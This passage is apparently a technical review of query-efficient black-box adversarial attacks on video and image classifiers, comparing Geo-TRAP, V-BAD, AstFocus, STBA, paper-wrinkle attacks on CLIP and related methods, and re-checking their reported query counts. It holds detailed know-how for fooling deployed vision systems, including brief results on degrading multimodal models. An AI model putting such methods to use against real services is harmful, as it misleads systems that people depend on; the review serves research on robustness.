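The attacker draws the entries themselves from the normal distribution, so a scale near 1 with almost no shift is only one of many possible warps. The warps are therefore much more drastic than the small rotations and shifts of earlier attacks. The table shows four invented draws for a translation-dilation warp, with coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the frame.

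| Scale | Shift (across, down) | Noise in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.3, −0.2) | Half-size noise on a quarter of the frame, zeros elsewhere |
| 1.6 | (−0.4, 0.5) | Enlarged noise over the whole frame |
| −0.8 | (0.1, 0) | Noise turned by 180 degrees on 64% of the frame |
| 0.3 | (1.5, 0.2) | None, because the noise lies beyond the edge |

The coordinate range of −1 to 1 is an assumption. The paper's equations number the pixels from 1, but with that numbering, a shift drawn from this distribution would usually move the noise by only a pixel or two. Li and colleagues report that shifts sometimes move the noise out of view, which fits the assumed range much better. With that range, about 21% of frames would receive no noise in a given iteration (own calculation).

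The choice of transformation family affects the size of the warped noise as well as the number of parameters. With the matrices above, a translation-dilation warp shrinks the noise in 68% of frames, a similarity warp shrinks it in 39%, and an affine warp reduces its area in 63% (own calculations). An experiment that compares the three families therefore also compares different amounts of shrinking and enlarging.

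### Counting the search space

With independent noise in every frame, the attacker draws 602,112 numbers for each candidate pattern. Geo-TRAP needs one noise frame of 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers, plus D numbers to warp it for each of the 16 frames.

| Source of the pattern | Noise values | Warp parameters | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in each frame | 602,112 | 0 | 602,112 | |
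| Translation-dilation | 37,632 | 48 | 37,680 | 15.98-fold |
| Similarity | 37,632 | 64 | 37,696 | 15.97-fold |
| Affine | 37,632 | 96 | 37,728 | 15.96-fold |

For a video of F frames with N pixel values each, the reduction is

FN / (N + FD)

which is always less than F. A 16-frame video can't give a reduction of 16-fold or more, however simple the warp. For a single image, the formula gives slightly less than 1, because the attacker still needs a full frame of noise and now has to draw the warp parameters too.

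Li and colleagues describe Geo-TRAP as reducing the search to a small group of parameters that define the geometric operations. That is true of how the noise changes from frame to frame, but those parameters make up only 48 of the 37,680 numbers in the search (0.13%). The rest are ordinary random noise. The team's conference slides describe the search space more clearly, dividing it into an image space and a space of transformation parameters.

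The count also applies only to one candidate pattern. The estimate v and the noise in the finished video still have 602,112 values each. If the attacker kept the same 16 warps throughout, all candidates and their sum would lie in one subspace of at most 37,632 dimensions. But each iteration draws new warps, which changes the subspace. The sum of two patterns is generally not a warped copy of any single noise frame, so v can gradually approach gradients that no single candidate could match (own derivation). A search restricted to a fixed set of tiles or low frequencies can't do this.

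### What the warp adds beyond the smaller count

A simpler attack can make the search space just as small by repeating one noise frame unchanged in all 16 frames. Li and colleagues compared this with Geo-TRAP and with independent noise on 1,000 videos, measuring the cosine between the estimated and true gradients after the first iteration. v contains only one pattern then, so the cosine measures how well a single candidate lines up with the true gradient.

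| Noise | Numbers per candidate | Cosine, targeted | Cosine, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in each frame | 602,112 | 0.00098 | 0.00099 |
| One frame repeated | 37,632 | 0.00083 | 0.00106 |
| Geo-TRAP | 37,680 | 0.00200 | 0.00149 |

A single random pattern in 602,112 dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.00103 by chance (own calculation), close to the result for independent noise.

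Repeating the same noise in every frame cuts the number of values to search 16-fold but brings no consistent benefit. A restricted search captures more of the gradient only if the smaller space holds more than its proportional share of the gradient's squared length, here 6.25%. The measured cosines imply that the space of repeated noise holds roughly 4% in targeted attacks and 7% in untargeted ones (own calculation). The best change to a given pixel evidently varies a lot from frame to frame.

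Geo-TRAP uses almost exactly as many numbers as repeated noise, yet its cosine is about 2.4 times as high in targeted attacks and 1.4 times as high in untargeted ones. The warp must therefore help in some way other than by reducing how many numbers are used. The advantage also held in the supplementary experiments with other losses and on both of the video data sets tested.

Li and colleagues suggest that noise structured over time is more likely to disrupt the motion in a video. In Geo-TRAP, all 16 frames share one source of noise, but the attacker draws each frame's warp separately, so the noise in neighbouring frames is no more alike than the noise in the first and last. It might fill one frame, shrink into a corner in the next and then disappear, rather than drift or grow smoothly as the video plays.

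This makes it doubtful that the shared noise frame explains the higher cosine similarity. Sharing the frame would help if the gradients of two video frames tended to match after two unrelated shifts and changes of scale. For a gradient with fine detail, the matches and mismatches should mostly cancel out over many draws, so Geo-TRAP would do about as well with fresh noise in every frame. This is an inference from the sampling rule, and the paper doesn't test it.

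Enlarging the noise makes it smoother by spreading each random value over several neighbouring pixels, much as the tiles in *Prior Convictions* do. There is good evidence that this kind of smoothness suits image classifiers. For 5,000 ImageNet images, Ilyas and colleagues averaged each image's gradient over square tiles and found that the result still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the original, even with large tiles. If video gradients are also similar from one pixel to the next, enlarged noise should line up with them better than fine-grained noise does. Li and colleagues didn't isolate this effect, but they found that scaling the noise without shifting it took fewer queries than shifting it without scaling.

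The amount of smoothing depends on the direction in which the software applies the matrix. In the paper's equations, the matrix maps a position in the noise frame to a position in the video frame, so a scale of 0.5 halves the size of the noise. Only 5% of frames would then have noise enlarged to at least twice its original size. Many warping functions apply the matrix in the opposite direction, as *Spatial Transformer Networks* does, so a scale of 0.5 doubles the size of the noise, and 38% of frames would have noise enlarged at least that much (own calculations). Smoothness would be a much more convincing explanation under the second convention.

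*Motion-Excited Sampler* provides some indirect support. It warps the noise to follow the original video's movement, and pixels that move the same way receive the same noise value, so a still background can become one large uniform patch. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, its cosines were 0.00142 and 0.00119, between those of repeated noise and Geo-TRAP. Zhang and colleagues credit the movement pattern for their attack's success, but the patches also make the noise smoother, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

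When a warp shrinks the noise or moves it partly out of view, the rest of the frame contains zeros, so the two queries test a change to only some parts of some frames. Leaving out pixels at random wouldn't improve the average alignment with the gradient, because the omitted pixels would matter as much on average as the others. Geo-TRAP, however, leaves out the corners more often than the centre, which would help if the gesture or action usually takes place in the middle of the picture. With coordinates from −1 to 1 and the matrix applied as in the paper, the noise reaches the centre of a frame only if the scale is larger in absolute value than both shifts. All three are drawn from the same distribution, so this happens one time in three. The noise reaches any given corner about one time in five (own calculations).

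Li and colleagues note that the noise in the finished video can also be sparse, but this probably applies only to attacks that succeed quickly. A pixel value stays unchanged only while its entry in v is exactly zero. Any nonzero entry, however small, moves the pixel value by the full step h. After ten iterations, only about 2% of the values at the centre and 11% of those in the corners would still be unchanged (own calculation, under the same assumptions).

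To separate these explanations, an attacker could draw a new noise frame for each video frame and warp it as before. The noise would be just as smooth and sparse, but the frames would no longer share a source, and a candidate would need more than 602,112 numbers. If the cosine stayed near 0.002 in targeted attacks, the advantage would come from the shape of the noise within each frame, but if it fell back to about 0.001, the advantage would depend on the shared source.

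## What the video experiments show

Li and colleagues tested Geo-TRAP on two collections of short videos. UCF-101 covers 101 human actions, such as biking or applying lipstick, and they attacked one video of each. Jester contains 27 hand gestures that look much alike in a still, so a classifier has to rely on movement. They attacked four videos of each gesture. In both collections, they used only videos that the classifier had labelled correctly.

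The experiments attacked four classifiers. C3D and I3D apply filters across space and time together, SlowFast processes the video at two frame rates, and TPN is designed to recognize actions at several speeds. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. Each untargeted attack could use up to 60,000 queries, and each targeted attack up to 200,000.

### Queries saved over earlier attacks

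These tests compare Geo-TRAP with two other attacks. The motion-excited sampler warps its noise to follow the video's movement. The heuristic attack, introduced in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019), changes only selected frames and regions. The tables give the success rate and the average number of queries, with failed attacks included. The last column shows how many fewer queries Geo-TRAP used than the motion-excited sampler (own calculation).

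Untargeted attacks:

| Data set, classifier | Heuristic attack | Motion-excited sampler | Geo-TRAP | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester, C3D | 99.0%, 4,699 | 99.0%, 4,549 | 100%, 1,602 | 65% |
| Jester, SlowFast | 98.1%, 3,572 | 100%, 1,906 | 100%, 521 | 73% |
| Jester, TPN | 82.0%, 4,679 | 91.3%, 6,269 | 92.4%, 3,315 | 47% |
| Jester, I3D | 98.1%, 4,248 | 99.4%, 3,029 | 100%, 1,599 | 47% |
| UCF-101, C3D | 70.2%, 5,206 | 81.6%, 14,336 | 86.2%, 11,490 | 20% |
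| UCF-101, SlowFast | 87.2%, 3,507 | 97.2%, 4,673 | 98.8%, 1,547 | 67% |
| UCF-101, TPN | 71.8%, 6,539 | 75.8%, 20,369 | 76.1%, 17,716 | 13% |
| UCF-101, I3D | 84.7%, 6,949 | 94.4%, 7,400 | 97.4%, 4,887 | 34% |

Targeted attacks:

| Data set, classifier | Heuristic attack | Motion-excited sampler | Geo-TRAP | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester, C3D | 46.3%, 15,595 | 98.2%, 26,704 | 100%, 6,198 | 77% |
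| Jester, SlowFast | 98.1%, 30,768 | 100%, 33,087 | 100%, 7,788 | 76% |
| Jester, TPN | 44.4%, 12,006 | 80.9%, 63,721 | 92.6%, 41,294 | 35% |
| Jester, I3D | 77.8%, 31,088 | 90.7%, 39,037 | 98.2%, 19,542 | 50% |
| UCF-101, C3D | 29.0%, 26,741 | 71.1%, 100,467 | 85.8%, 71,820 | 29% |
| UCF-101, SlowFast | 61.4%, 22,152 | 86.0%, 57,126 | 95.0%, 21,878 | 62% |
| UCF-101, TPN | 36.4%, 71,828 | 31.6%, 151,409 | 40.0%, 141,629 | 6% |
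| UCF-101, I3D | 43.7%, 92,244 | 59.6%, 96,498 | 74.6%, 76,708 | 21% |

Geo-TRAP beat the motion-excited sampler in every row of the results table, but the reduction in queries depends heavily on the classifier and the videos. In targeted attacks, Geo-TRAP reduced queries by an average of 60% on Jester and 29% on UCF-101. The paper's introduction reports a reduction of about 73.55% for targeted attacks on Jester, along with a rise of 1.8 percentage points in success rate. Only the C3D row has that rise, and its reduction in queries is 76.8%.

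The larger reduction in queries on Jester is consistent with the suggestion by Li and colleagues that Geo-TRAP's noise disrupts motion. However, Jester is also easier to attack, and the two data sets differ in many ways besides their reliance on movement.

When many attacks fail, the average query count depends more on the failure rate than on how quickly the successful attacks finish. In targeted attacks on TPN with UCF-101, the motion-excited sampler failed on 68% of videos and Geo-TRAP on 60%. If each failure used all 200,000 queries, successful attacks averaged about 46,000 queries with the sampler and 54,000 with Geo-TRAP (own calculation). Geo-TRAP's 6% saving in average queries would then come entirely from videos on which it succeeded and the sampler did not.

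At least one reported average can't have been computed by that rule. In untargeted attacks on TPN with Jester, Geo-TRAP failed on 7.6% of videos. Counted at 60,000 queries each, those failures alone would add 4,560 to the average, but the reported average is 3,315.

The heuristic attack has low query counts in some rows for a different reason. Li and colleagues found that its gradient estimate fell to zero after some iterations and it then stopped querying, so many of its failed attacks ended early. They also set no pixel limit for it, because it changes fewer pixels. In untargeted attacks on C3D with Jester, its most heavily altered frames had roughly four times the squared pixel error of Geo-TRAP's (own calculation).

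Geo-TRAP's advantage over the motion-excited sampler also held at pixel limits of 8 and 16. In all 48 comparisons across the three limits, it used fewer queries and succeeded at least as often. To measure the effect of chance, Li and colleagues repeated the targeted attacks on I3D with Jester five times at the limit of 16. The sampler averaged 23,746 queries and Geo-TRAP 8,912, but single runs of Geo-TRAP ranged from 5,758 to 11,782. A gap of a few per cent between two attacks in one run is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

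### Which warps worked best

Li and colleagues report that three warp parameters per frame work better than four or six, and suggest that the extra parameters enlarge the search space unnecessarily. They also tried scaling alone and shifting alone. These are the average queries for untargeted attacks on Jester:

| Warp | Parameters per frame | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
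| Scaling only | 1 | 1,407 | 325 | 3,574 | 1,239 |
| Shift only | 2 | 3,340 | 1,316 | 5,305 | 3,943 |
| Shift and scaling | 3 | 1,602 | 521 | 3,315 | 1,599 |
| Shift, scaling and rotation | 4 | 1,621 | 532 | 3,746 | 1,629 |
| Affine | 6 | 2,716 | 1,057 | 4,579 | 2,679 |

The 12 comparisons include targeted attacks on Jester and untargeted attacks on UCF-101. Attacks with three parameters beat those with six in all 12, but beat those with four in only eight, often by margins smaller than the variation between runs. Scaling alone was the best choice in eight of the 12.

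The number of parameters can't be the main reason. Shifting alone has only two parameters, yet it performed worst in all 12 comparisons, behind even the six-parameter affine warp. Going from three parameters to six also barely enlarges the search space.

The better warps all include scaling, which may help because enlarged noise is smoother. An affine warp gains less, perhaps because it can stretch the noise in one direction and squeeze it in another.

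### Other ways to shrink the search

Repeating one noise frame throughout the video makes the search space almost exactly as small as Geo-TRAP's, but it gave worse gradient estimates on the 1,000 videos described earlier. Zhang and colleagues had already compared repeated noise with independent noise in complete attacks. They used 30 videos from UCF-101 and 80 from Kinetics-400, a larger dataset of human action videos. They attacked I3D and TSN, a classifier that samples frames from across the video.

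| Data set, classifier | Independent noise | One frame repeated | Motion-excited sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, I3D | 95.0%, 11,416 | 96.3%, 8,258 | 100%, 3,089 |
| Kinetics-400, TSN | 89.9%, 15,966 | 96.3%, 8,392 | 100%, 2,494 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 90.0%, 15,798 | 93.3%, 22,908 | 100%, 6,876 |
| UCF-101, TSN | 70.0%, 30,337 | 90.0%, 16,620 | 100%, 8,399 |

Repeating the noise helped in three of the four cases, but on I3D with UCF-101 it took 45% more queries. The motion-excited sampler did much better in all four.

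Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the movement pattern was responsible. They kept the still parts of the motion map and replaced the values in the moving parts with either random numbers or numbers that counted upwards. On I3D with Kinetics-400, the average number of queries rose from 3,089 to 10,250 with random numbers and 8,610 with counting numbers. Both replacements also broke up the uniform patches of noise that real movement produces, so the test doesn't show whether the attack depends on the right motion or just the patches.

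Another of their results supports the explanation based on patches. The sampler can take its motion from optical flow, which estimates the movement of every pixel, or from the coarser motion vectors in compressed video, which cover blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The coarser vectors needed fewer queries in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues think this is because larger blocks capture the overall movement more accurately, but larger blocks also make the noise smoother, which could also explain the result.

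The choice of loss had an effect of similar size. For I3D on UCF-101, the sampler averaged 13,217 queries with a loss based on probabilities and 6,876 with a loss based on raw class scores. A comparison of noise patterns is therefore fair only if the attacks use the same loss.

V-BAD chooses its patches without using motion. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first black-box attack framework for video. It first attacks image classifiers that the attacker owns, which gives a tentative sign, plus or minus, for the change to each pixel value. It then divides each frame into 64 patches and queries the video classifier to estimate one weight per patch. A negative weight reverses all the signs in that patch. A 32-frame video requires only 2,048 weights.

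V-BAD needed fewer queries when it grouped pixels into square patches than when it grouped scattered pixels at random, even with the same number of groups. On 20 categories of UCF-101, it averaged 49,797 queries with square patches and 77,881 with random groups. Both versions always succeeded.

Another version skipped the image classifiers and set every sign to plus. It succeeded on only 70% of videos. Its average of 51,786 queries was nearly as low, but that figure excludes failures. Counting each failure as 300,000 queries, the limit, raises the average to about 126,000 (own calculation).

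The heuristic attack starts with a video from another class and looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original video. To narrow the search, it undoes the changes to one frame at a time, ranks the frames by how much this affects the classifier's confidence, and tries to leave the frames with the least effect unaltered. It also alters only visually prominent regions.

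Selecting frames helped less than selecting regions. For untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the median number of queries was 17,998 with no restriction, 16,292 with selected frames, and 12,940 with selected frames and regions. In targeted attacks, selecting frames alone raised the median from 207,945 to 313,229, because about 40% of the queries were used to find the frames. Selecting regions as well lowered the median to 167,217.

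AstFocus, the attack in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023), chooses frames and regions while it runs. One small network chooses the frames, and another chooses a 65-by-65-pixel square in each. The attack estimates the gradient only within those squares. After each step, it adjusts both networks, mainly according to how much the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up has narrowed.

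On 20 videos from HMDB-51, another dataset of human actions, an attack on C3D that didn't select frames or squares succeeded 73% of the time and averaged 3,662 queries. AstFocus, which does select them, raised the success rate to 100% and cut the average to 2,227 queries. Selecting them at random gave a success rate of 87% and an average of 2,632 queries, so random selection achieved about 70% of the reduction in queries (own calculation). A random subspace brings no expected gain in a single gradient estimate, so this reduction must have another source, which can't be determined from this test.

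The more recent *TenAd* (2025) uses low-rank tensors to reduce the search. In the simplest case, a low-rank pattern is the product of four lists of numbers, one each for the frames, rows, columns and colour channels. For the videos in the Geo-TRAP tests, that would take 16 + 112 + 112 + 3 = 243 numbers (own calculation). *TenAd* also criticises the heuristic attack for the number of queries it needs to find its key frames.

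### A second test with tighter limits

Wei, Wang and Yan also ran Geo-TRAP and its rivals again, using the code that their developers had released. They allowed only 15,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones, and again counted failures in the averages. The tests covered three data sets and four classifiers: C3D, SlowFast, TSN and TSM, which shares information between neighbouring frames. These are some of the results:

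| Attack, data set, classifier | V-BAD | Motion-excited sampler | Geo-TRAP | AstFocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, UCF-101, C3D | 75%, 4,890 | 62%, 8,132 | 75%, 7,045 | 90%, 4,224 |
| Untargeted, UCF-101, SlowFast | 77%, 4,089 | 77%, 5,166 | 84%, 4,334 | 93%, 1,435 |
| Untargeted, Kinetics-400, C3D | 90%, 3,444 | 96%, 2,485 | 96%, 3,436 | 100%, 1,055 |
| Untargeted, Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 86%, 2,732 | 92%, 2,282 | 94%, 1,646 | 100%, 851 |
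| Targeted, UCF-101, C3D | 60%, 20,234 | 47%, 20,690 | 77%, 17,340 | 88%, 13,470 |
| Targeted, UCF-101, SlowFast | 53%, 19,423 | 56%, 17,928 | 62%, 16,506 | 85%, 13,660 |
| Targeted, Kinetics-400, C3D | 52%, 22,070 | 70%, 15,679 | 90%, 12,260 | 92%, 10,840 |
| Targeted, Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 44%, 19,970 | 40%, 20,264 | 86%, 9,594 | 98%, 7,572 |

Geo-TRAP still used fewer queries than the motion-excited sampler in 23 of 24 comparisons, but usually by a smaller margin than in the original tests. In targeted attacks, it used 5% to 53% fewer queries, and the average reduction was a little over a fifth (own calculation). On SlowFast with UCF-101, the reduction was 8%, compared with 62% originally. The networks were trained separately, which may explain part of the difference. The lower query limit also narrows the gap between the two methods, because a failed attack now adds at most 30,000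 queries to the total instead of 200,000.

Li and colleagues left V-BAD out of the original comparison because the motion-excited sampler had outperformed it in earlier tests. But here, V-BAD used fewer queries than Geo-TRAP in 10 of the 12 untargeted comparisons, although it succeeded less often in seven and usually made slightly larger pixel changes. In targeted attacks, Geo-TRAP used fewer queries in every comparison.

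One of those ten comparisons is doubtful. For untargeted attacks on UCF-101, Geo-TRAP is listed with 3,782 queries on both TSM and TSN, despite success rates of 88% and 75%. If each failed attack counts as 15,000 queries, the successful attacks on TSN would have averaged only about 43 queries (own calculation), so the TSN query count is probably a copying error.

AstFocus had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries in all 24 comparisons. Its developers ran the tests and had tuned its settings on HMDB-51 videos, but its lead was often large. Against SlowFast on UCF-101, for example, its untargeted attacks used a third as many queries as Geo-TRAP's.

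### Attacks that see only the label

Geo-TRAP, V-BAD and the motion-excited sampler all estimate gradients from the classifier's scores. Jiang, Chen and colleagues note in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) that these attacks work poorly when the classifier returns only a label.

The STDE attack covers part of some frames with a rectangle cut from a video of another class. Four coordinates define the rectangle in each frame, and a yes-or-no value determines whether the frame gets one. A 16-frame video therefore needs only 80 numbers (own calculation). The attack starts with rectangles large enough to change the label, then uses an evolutionary search to shrink them while keeping the wrong label.

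On UCF-101, both untargeted and targeted STDE attacks succeeded on every video, using about 2,600 to 2,850 queries. This perfect success rate is largely due to the method, since every search starts from a video that already fools the classifier. The area covered is more informative. On average, untargeted attacks covered 0.7% to 4.1% of the video, while targeted attacks covered 9% to 19%. Viewers can see these patches, and a video with a fifth of its area taken from a video of another action may no longer have one clearly correct label.

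An attacker can also prepare the noise without querying the target. In *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) do this with a substitute classifier trained on a different data set. They pick a random direction in the substitute's internal features and take one gradient step to change the video so that its features move that way. If the target still gives the video the same label, they try a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

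The attack used a substitute model trained on UCF-101 and could change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. Its first attempt fooled a Kinetics-400 classifier on 17% of the videos the classifier normally labelled correctly. That attempt needs no feedback from the target, so 17% is the success rate without any queries. Success rose to 29% with 10 attempts and 33% with 100, but only to 35% with 1,000. Random noise reached 5% after 1,000 attempts.

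Gupta and colleagues also attacked two video transformers, MViT and its second version. With 100 attempts, the attack fooled the four convolutional networks on 27% to 35% of videos, but the transformers on only 14% and 9%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this difference to transformers being more robust. However, the substitute was a convolutional network, so its noise may just transfer better to other convolutional networks. Nearly all the classifiers in the other experiments are convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier, and none of the experiments includes a video-language model, which answers written questions about a video.

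## Deformations with more parameters and changes of viewpoint

Rotations, shifts and affine warps move every pixel by one rule with a few parameters. An attacker can use more parameters, up to the point where each pixel moves separately, which takes more than 100,000 parameters for an ordinary photograph. An attacker can also turn the photographed object or move the camera. This takes only three to six parameters, but it can reveal sides of the object that no warp of the original photograph could show.

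### A separate displacement for each pixel

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced stAdv, an attack that searches over flow fields. A flow field gives each pixel i of the new image a displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ). The pixel takes its value from the point

(uᵢ + Δuᵢ, vᵢ + Δvᵢ)

in the original image, with bilinear interpolation. An image of h by w pixels therefore needs 2hw numbers. At 299 by 299 pixels that is 178,802, compared with the 268,203 values of a free change to all three colours. For greyscale digits 28 pixels wide, the flow field has 1,568 numbers, twice as many as the image has pixel values.

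A flow field barely shrinks the search space, but it does restrict what can change. For small displacements, the change to a pixel is roughly

Δuᵢ × (horizontal slope of the brightness) + Δvᵢ × (vertical slope)

A small flow acts like added noise that can appear only on edges and textures (own derivation). Moving pixels around in a clear sky changes nothing, but at an edge where the brightness rises by 100 levels from one pixel to the next, moving a tenth of a pixel changes the value by about 10 levels.

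A flow field without limits could rearrange the picture completely, so stAdv adds a smoothness penalty:

Σₚ Σ_q √[(Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²]

Here p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. The attack minimises its usual loss plus 0.05 times this penalty. Shifting the whole image has zero penalty because all the pixels move together. With four neighbours per pixel, the penalty is 8 for moving a single pixel one place and about 2,050 for rotating a 32-by-32 image by 30 degrees (own calculations). The penalty is therefore lower for small local movements than for large rotations. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, whatever the weight of the penalty, such attacks tend to shuffle pixels within a few regions rather than change the overall shape.

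stAdv follows the model's gradient, so it isn't a black-box attack. Gradients work much better here than they did for rotations, probably because thousands of small displacements add up in the same way as thousands of small pixel changes. In targeted attacks, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.9% of MNIST digits and 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images.

Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of photographs, one original and one altered, side by side for two seconds. The participants chose the altered photograph as the more realistic 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

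### Searching flow fields with queries

Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, turned this idea into a score-based black-box attack. STBA estimates gradients in much the same way as the NES attack on pixels, but its random patterns are displacements:

1. Blur the image slightly and subtract the blurred copy from the original, which leaves only the fine detail.
2. Draw ten random flow fields around the current estimate.
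3. Warp the fine detail with each field, add the blurred copy back and query the model.
4. Average the ten random patterns, weighted by their losses, and use the result to update the estimate.
5. Clip the displacements to a limit that grows during the attack, and check whether the label has changed.

The loss combines the margin with five times the smoothness penalty. The table compares the success rates of STBA, Square Attack and AdvFlow on CIFAR-10, against an ordinary network and two networks trained to resist small pixel changes. AdvFlow searches the internal variables of an image generator.

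| Network | Query limit | Square Attack | AdvFlow | STBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1,000 | 90.3% | 64.7% | 99.6% |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 10,000 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 100% |
| HYDRA, robust | 1,000 | 13.3% | 36.2% | 67.3% |
| HYDRA, robust | 10,000 | 20.9% | 58.6% | 98.2% |
| FastAdv, robust | 1,000 | 23.1% | 50.4% | 80.1% |
| FastAdv, robust | 10,000 | 34.1% | 72.9% | 96.8% |

The smaller search space can't explain much of this lead. Other things being equal, cutting the number of dimensions by a third raises the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients by only about 22% (own calculation).

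The rules of the comparison probably matter more. Square Attack and AdvFlow could change each pixel value by at most about 13 levels, while STBA limited the displacements. On ImageNet, STBA's typical change was smaller, at about 3.5 levels compared with 12.5 for Square Attack and 5.5 for AdvFlow (own calculation from the reported signal-to-noise ratios). But STBA could make larger changes at edges, and networks trained against small pixel changes had not learned to resist these larger changes.

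Liu and colleagues say STBA outperforms the other attacks on every model, but their results include exceptions. On two robust models for STL-10, another set of photographs, AdvFlow succeeded on 75% and 74% of images with 1,000 queries, while STBA succeeded on 62% and 63%. Several of the other attacks' figures for ImageNet are identical to those for STL-10, which suggests a copying error.

On VGG-19 with a limit of 1,000 queries, STBA succeeded on more than 99% of images and averaged 142 queries on CIFAR-10 and 205 on ImageNet. These averages must exclude failed attacks, because another version of STBA in the same test failed on 69% of CIFAR-10 images but has a reported average of only 387 queries. Counting those failures at 1,000 queries each would bring its average to over 680.

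The other version of STBA warped the blurred copy instead of the fine detail. Its success rate on ImageNet was only 28%, and its images differed more from the originals on a measure of visual similarity. This is surprising given Guo and colleagues' finding that low-frequency noise made black-box attacks more efficient. However, their attacks used fewer queries because they searched over fewer parameters, while both versions of STBA search a full flow field.

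STBA's test on commercial services is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues sent one altered image to services from Google, Tencent and Baidu, and the labels changed on all three. Baidu's top label went from "Building" to "Street", but "Street" was already among the five labels it gave the original image.

### Wrinkles with a few searched parameters

An attacker can generate an irregular warp using more parameters than the six of an affine warp but fewer than a full flow field. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Surfaces Lie* with an attack that imitates creases in paper or cloth.

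The attack starts with an imaginary surface whose height z varies across the picture. The surface is the sum of large, medium and small wrinkles. At each scale, it adds up ripples around K random centres:

z_s = Σₖ a × φ(dₖ) × exp(−λdₖ)

Here dₖ is the distance to centre k, a sets the height of the ripples, and λ sets how quickly they fade. The function φ is a sine wave for large and small wrinkles, and the average of a sine and a cosine for medium ones. Large wrinkles have 2 to 4 centres, medium ones have 4 to 6, and small ones have 6 to 8.

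The attack then moves the picture's content according to the slope of the surface:

Δu = γᵤ × ∂z/∂u

Δv = γᵥ × ∂z/∂v

Content on a flat crest stays in place, while content on its two sides moves in opposite directions. This stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others.

Finally, the attack multiplies each pixel's brightness by b + βẑ, where ẑ is the height rescaled to run from 0 to 1. b can be as low as 0.4 and β is at most 0.4, though Hu and colleagues call the adjustment mild. With both at mid-range, a point at medium height loses a quarter of its brightness, or about 64 levels for a white pixel (own calculation).

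The attack searches 17 parameters: 13 for the shapes of the wrinkles, two for the size of the displacement and two for brightness (own count). It draws the positions of the centres, another 24 to 36 numbers, at random for each query. The same 17 parameters can therefore fool the model on one query and fail on the next. This makes the search noisy, since a candidate may rank highly because of where its centres happened to fall.

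A genetic search keeps a population of eight candidates and makes up to 350 evaluations per image. Until the label changes, each candidate's fitness is

0.7 × attack score + 0.3 × visual similarity

The attack score rises as the probability of the correct class falls. Once a candidate fools the model, its fitness becomes 1 plus a bonus for visual similarity, so every success ranks above every failure. The search can then continue, looking for a more natural-looking success. In one reported result, giving visual similarity more weight made the attack more successful and the images less natural, which doesn't fit this formula. The experiment may have swapped the two weights.

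Hu and colleagues tested the attack on four versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. They used 300 photographs from the COCO collection, ten from each of 30 categories. The table gives the models' accuracy under attack. The first three attacks change lighting or shadows, and ITA stands for "illumination transformation attack".

| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
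|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural light | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| ITA | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Wrinkles, random | 52% | 68% | 75% | 53% |
| Wrinkles, best | 43% | 58% | 66% | 42% |

The genetic search adds 9 to 11 percentage points to the damage from random wrinkles. This is a small gain for 350 evaluations if the random version draws once per image. If each draw independently had a 46% chance of fooling OpenCLIP, ten draws would fool it on nearly every image (own calculation). So either many images resist almost all such wrinkles, or the random version already includes some searching.

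It is unclear from these results how much of the damage comes from geometry, because Hu and colleagues didn't test the wrinkles without the brightness change. The natural light and shadow attacks did fairly little damage, but ITA came within three percentage points (about nine images) of the best wrinkles on OpenCLIP. Wrinkles had a much clearer lead on EVA-CLIP.

The altered images also worsened the output of models that write captions and answer questions, although the attack hadn't queried those models. With images made to fool OpenAI CLIP, LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 78.6 to 54.5 and its share of correct answers fell from 68% to 45%. OpenFlamingo's caption score fell from 70.2 to 30.2 and its share of correct answers from 45% to 14%. GPT-4 judged the captions and answers. However, every model tested had the same type of image encoder as the CLIP model, so the results are weak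 evidence about systems with different encoders.

These experiments did not use printed or folded images, and it would be hard to make a real crease match 17 chosen parameters and a particular set of centres. GPT-4o rated the best wrinkled images at 2.3 to 2.7 for naturalness, compared with 3.65 for the originals, so the changes were probably visible.

### Turning the object

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched over the poses of three-dimensional computer models. Three rotation angles (yaw, pitch and roll) and three position coordinates define each pose, and a renderer turns it into an image for the classifier. The 30 models included school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights. Inception-v3 recognized 83% of ordinary views of these models.

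For random poses, the median accuracy across the objects was only 3.09%. But the poses varied widely and included vehicles that were upside down or far from the camera, and most of the correct answers came when the object was close. Alcorn and colleagues themselves consider classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

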